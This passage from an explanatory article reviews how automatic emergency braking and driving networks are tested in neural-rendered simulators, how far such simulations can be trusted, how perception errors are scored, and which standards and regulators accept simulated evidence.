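Sensor simulation runs the actual detector, with all its unlabelled weaknesses, on artificial signals. The older method creates these signals with a graphics engine like those in video games. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) uses CARLA, a free driving simulator, to reproduce three Euro NCAP scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists and generate artificial camera and lidar data. Engineers can place any person anywhere, but somebody has to model every coat and lamp post by hand. The images also look artificial, which is why Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided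 them.

Neural rendering starts from a recorded drive instead. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns from the recorded images what the scene looks like from different positions and directions. It can then render views from places the real car never went, and engineers can move or remove vehicles in the scene.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used this to turn 14 uneventful drives from nuScenes into emergencies. They removed the moving road users and put one vehicle back on a collision course. That vehicle stood in the car's lane, came towards the car on the wrong side of the road, or crossed from the side. If the car did not react, the two would collide after about 4 seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

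Each run repeats a loop. The renderer draws the images for the car's cameras, and the driving network plans a path for the next 3 seconds. A controller converts the plan into steering and acceleration, a simple vehicle model moves the car, and the renderer draws the view from the new position. (The published version of *NeuroNCAP* (2025) adds that braking can't exceed 6 m/s².) A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

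4 × (1 − v/v₀)

where v is the impact speed and v₀ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

### What the planners did

The researchers tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end networks that also output a list of detected objects. They ran each network alone, and then with a correction step that pushes the planned path away from those objects. For comparison, they wrote a very simple braking rule that used the same detections and stopped the car for anything less than 2 seconds ahead and within 2 metres of the car's centre line.

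| Driver | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Collisions, crossing vehicle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Simple brake, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
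| Simple brake, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

In the first column, the simple brake, using the networks' detections, avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles, so the networks had usually detected the vehicle but still planned a path into it. Motion-only simulation could not have exposed this failure, because these networks need images to drive.

No brake can prevent a collision with an oncoming vehicle, which explains the simple brake's 100% collision rate in those tests. The simple brake still cut the impact speed by about 45%. The correction step also had faults. It moved each point of the path separately, and in some runs it steered the car into the target and accelerated.

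Later networks do somewhat better. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 with oncoming vehicles, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports an average score of 2.25 and collisions in 59.4% of runs, which beats both original networks without correction but not VAD with correction.

These collision rates are not failure probabilities for real roads, because the researchers designed the conflicts by hand and didn't weight them using traffic data. The hundreds of runs also cover a narrow range of conditions, since they come from only 14 drives and all the variations of a drive share its street and light. The tests include no pedestrians, because the renderer could handle only rigid objects and a walking person changes shape. *NeuroNCAP* therefore demonstrates a method but provides no results for pedestrian braking. The renderer also couldn't reproduce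 rain accurately.

### Newer simulators

Simulators published in 2026 are faster and easier to edit. AlpaSim, an open simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, uses the same kind of loop. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim combines rendered camera images with a model of the ground and a map, which it uses to check for collisions and for cars leaving the road or their lane. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a version of openpilot, an open driver-assistance program, tested in AlpaSim and two other simulators built from real scenes. Running the same software in several simulators can reveal results that depend on the renderer. In the AlpaSim tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

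Many newer simulators use Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small, soft patches of colour and renders faster than the original NeRFs. However, a vehicle copied from a sunny street into a scene at dusk still looks sunlit. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) stores vehicles separately from the background, adjusts their colours to the light around them and adds shadows where they touch the road. In the densest traffic tested, it rendered 38 frames a second, compared with 12 for ordinary splatting, with almost the same image quality. Its 20 movable models are all vehicles, so it doesn't fill the gap for pedestrians.

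The scene also becomes less reliable as the car leaves the recorded path, because the renderer has to extrapolate beyond the recording. This is a problem for testing emergency manoeuvres, which can take the car off that path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces the reconstructed scene in AlpaSim with a video model that generates the camera images. Such a model isn't tied to one recording, but its images may look plausible and still be wrong. *FlowSim* (2026) skips the images and predicts the internal values that a trained driving network would have computed from them. In this way it resembles an error model for networks that don't output a list of objects.

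### Failing for the right reasons

A rendered test can make a detector look worse or better than it is. The detector may miss a vehicle because the renderer smeared its outline, which *NeuroNCAP*'s renderer sometimes did with very close objects. Or it may detect a pedestrian easily because the renderer left out the glare, the dirt on the lens or the flash from a reflective strip. Engineers notice the first kind of error fairly soon because they investigate failures, but the second kind can go unnoticed because they don't investigate passes.

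Ljungbergh and colleagues measured the gap by giving both networks the original images from the 14 drives, followed by rendered images of the same moments.

| | UniAD, real | UniAD, rendered | VAD, real | VAD, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score (0 to 1) | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.449 | 0.413 |
| Average distance from the recorded path over 3 seconds | 1.16 m | 1.24 m | 1.01 m | 1.16 m |

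The edited scenes had no real images to compare with, so the test was how often the networks detected the inserted vehicle. At 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected 97% of stationary vehicles and 83% of oncoming ones. At 15 to 25 metres, VAD detected only 64% of crossing vehicles, partly because it covers only 15 metres to each side.

These figures support the main finding about stationary vehicles, but similar averages don't prove that the detector misses the same vehicles in real and rendered images. If it missed 10% of vehicles in each, and the two sets of misses were independent, the results would disagree for 18% of vehicles (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The simulation then wouldn't help identify which vehicles the detector misses in real images. A better comparison pairs each real image with its rendered copy and counts the disagreements.

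*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares whole simulated drives with a real one. It rebuilds a real drive past parked cars twice, once with ordinary graphics and once with Gaussian splatting. If the simulated car behaves differently from the real car only with the ordinary graphics, the images are the likely cause.

Chen, Tang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Changan write in *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing* (2025) that the industry has no agreed measure of how far to trust a simulation. They propose two measures. One is the correlation between the real and simulated curves of the car's control values over time, which exceeded 0.95 in their tests. The other is the relative error in when the car acts, which stayed below 5%. Both are necessary. Correlation compares only the shape of the curves, so a simulated car that braked half as hard throughout would still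 score 1. For a brake that triggers one second before impact, a 5% timing error is only 0.05 seconds, but that can still change the result of a run with no margin.

Simulations of rare failures are the hardest to validate. If a detector fails in one encounter out of 1,000, engineers need several thousand real encounters to check that the simulation fails as often, and simulation was meant to avoid those encounters. Checking whether the simulator reproduces known failures would take less testing. If it renders reflective workwear properly, the cars that failed ADAC's test should fail again in simulation when the dummy wears that workwear, and pass when it wears an ordinary safety vest.

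### Testing perception alone

Engineers can also test the real sensors without testing the braking. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how the car drives through real traffic while a more accurate reference system records the same scene, and software compares the two resulting lists of objects. The reference may be satellite receivers on the targets, as in the sensor tests by Perez and colleagues, or cameras on a drone. If engineers record the raw sensor data, they can run each new version of the software on it without driving again. Hoss and colleagues consider real recordings indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

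They distinguish three kinds of error: the software misses or invents an object, gets its position or speed wrong, or assigns it the wrong class. The usual accuracy scores average these errors over every object in view, though most of those objects don't matter at any given moment. A missed parked car across the street lowers the score as much as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper. Piazzoni and colleagues add that these scores don't account for how long a miss lasts, or whether the software places an object too close to the car or too far away. The consequences also depend on the driving software, because a cautious planner may tolerate errors that make another one crash.

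The earlier braking formula, c²/(2g), shows that a missed detection matters more when the car is closer to the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, a car needs a deceleration of 3.2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the software misses the pedestrian for the next 15 metres, the required deceleration doubles to 6.4 m/s². The same miss starting at 60 metres raises it only from 1.6 to 2.1 m/s².

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) build their scores on this idea in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would require and a ghost object by how much the car would slow down in response. They also calculate the steering needed to avoid a collision. On two public datasets, 65 to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. An engineer who improves average accuracy may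 therefore work mostly on errors that hardly affect safety. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and they present the scores as a way to find failures worth studying, not as a replacement for tests in which the car responds.

### Conditions that trigger failures

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed processor. A detector that misses a road worker has no fault in this sense, because every part is working as built. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". It requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. For the cars in ADAC's test, the reflective strips were a triggering condition, and the weakness was whatever made the detector stop recognising a person wearing them.

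Engineers first list the conditions they can think of, assess the danger from each, and improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to look for conditions nobody has thought of, using random sampling and long road trials. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the forerunner of the standard and found that it called for tests of perception but did not specify how to carry them out. Another standard, UL 4600, requires makers to report at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects as evidence that perception is good enough.

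ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, sorts dangerous situations by cause. Some arise from what other road users do, some from disturbances to perception, such as low sun or a dirty sensor, and some from disturbances to the car's motion, such as ice or wind. This division encourages engineers to cover perception as thoroughly as traffic, though a real accident can combine all three causes.

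*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, whose grid of 280 pedestrian scenarios came up earlier, applies ISO 21448 to a complete example. SMIRK is an open research system for pedestrian braking. A radar finds a possible obstacle, and a camera network decides whether it is a pedestrian. The paper publishes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The researchers deliberately kept those conditions narrow. Because the network may respond unpredictably to anything unlike its training images, SMIRK doesn't brake when a second network finds that the current image is too different from them.

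That check suppresses false activations from strange objects, but a pedestrian in an unusual coat may also look unfamiliar. A more basic limit of the safety case is that the researchers trained and tested the network on images from a simulator. The argument therefore doesn't have to address the gap between simulated and real sensing, but it also provides no evidence about detecting people on a real street. The safety case is useful as a worked example of how to connect a requirement on braking to requirements on the detector, its training images and its tests.

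### What authorities accept as proof

China has the most concrete rule for automatic braking. Its first mandatory standard for these systems, GB 39901-2025, takes effect on 1 January 2028 and includes an annex of requirements for simulated tests, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China* (2026). The February 2025 draft, *Technical requirements and testing methods for advanced emergency braking system*, allowed a maker to simulate some of the tests if it first validated its simulation tools. Under the draft, at least 30% of all tests and at least one run for each combination of speed and load had to take place on a track.

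The second condition is stricter. The draft required two runs per combination, so doing one on the track already put half the runs there. A third run, allowed after a failure, would lower the track share to one in three. The trade service DVN (2026) reports that the Chinese rule will allow simulation in up to 67% of use cases if the maker demonstrates its accuracy. The track run for each combination is a sensible safeguard, since it checks the simulation at every speed and load. But the draft's braking tests took place in daylight on a dry, open track, so agreement between simulation and track in those tests is no evidence that the simulated camera behaves correctly at night or in rain.

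A single accuracy figure is also not enough to show whether a sensor simulation is fit for safety testing. At the workshop DVN covered, the simulation company Ansys put the accuracy of its sensor tools at 97%. If the 3% error were in distance, it would be 40 cm at the point where a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake, which is tolerable. If it meant that the simulated detector gave the wrong result for three pedestrians in 100, the tool would be unfit to verify a failure rate of 1%.

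The UN's guidelines for assessing automated driving set five criteria for a simulation: its capability (what it can represent), its accuracy, the correctness of its data and code, its usability (including the training of the people who run it), and its fitness for purpose. The maker has to document all five, and an assessor can ask for physical tests to compare. These criteria are more thorough than a percentage but leave more to the assessor's judgement. For automatic braking in cars, Regulation 152 relies on the laboratory runs described earlier.

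Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), in force since January 2026, is a separate protocol for simulated evidence. Euro NCAP's spot checks also test a maker's simulations indirectly when the maker has used them for its predictions. Three checks in one scenario are weak evidence, since predictions that are wrong in 10% of cells would pass all three 73% of the time. Over all 30 checks in the six pedestrian crossing scenarios, their chance of passing every check falls below 5%.

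The checks compare only the outcome on the track, so a simulation with a poor camera model can pass if it predicts the right impact speed. They also don't cover the head-on tests, for which a maker may submit simulations alone.
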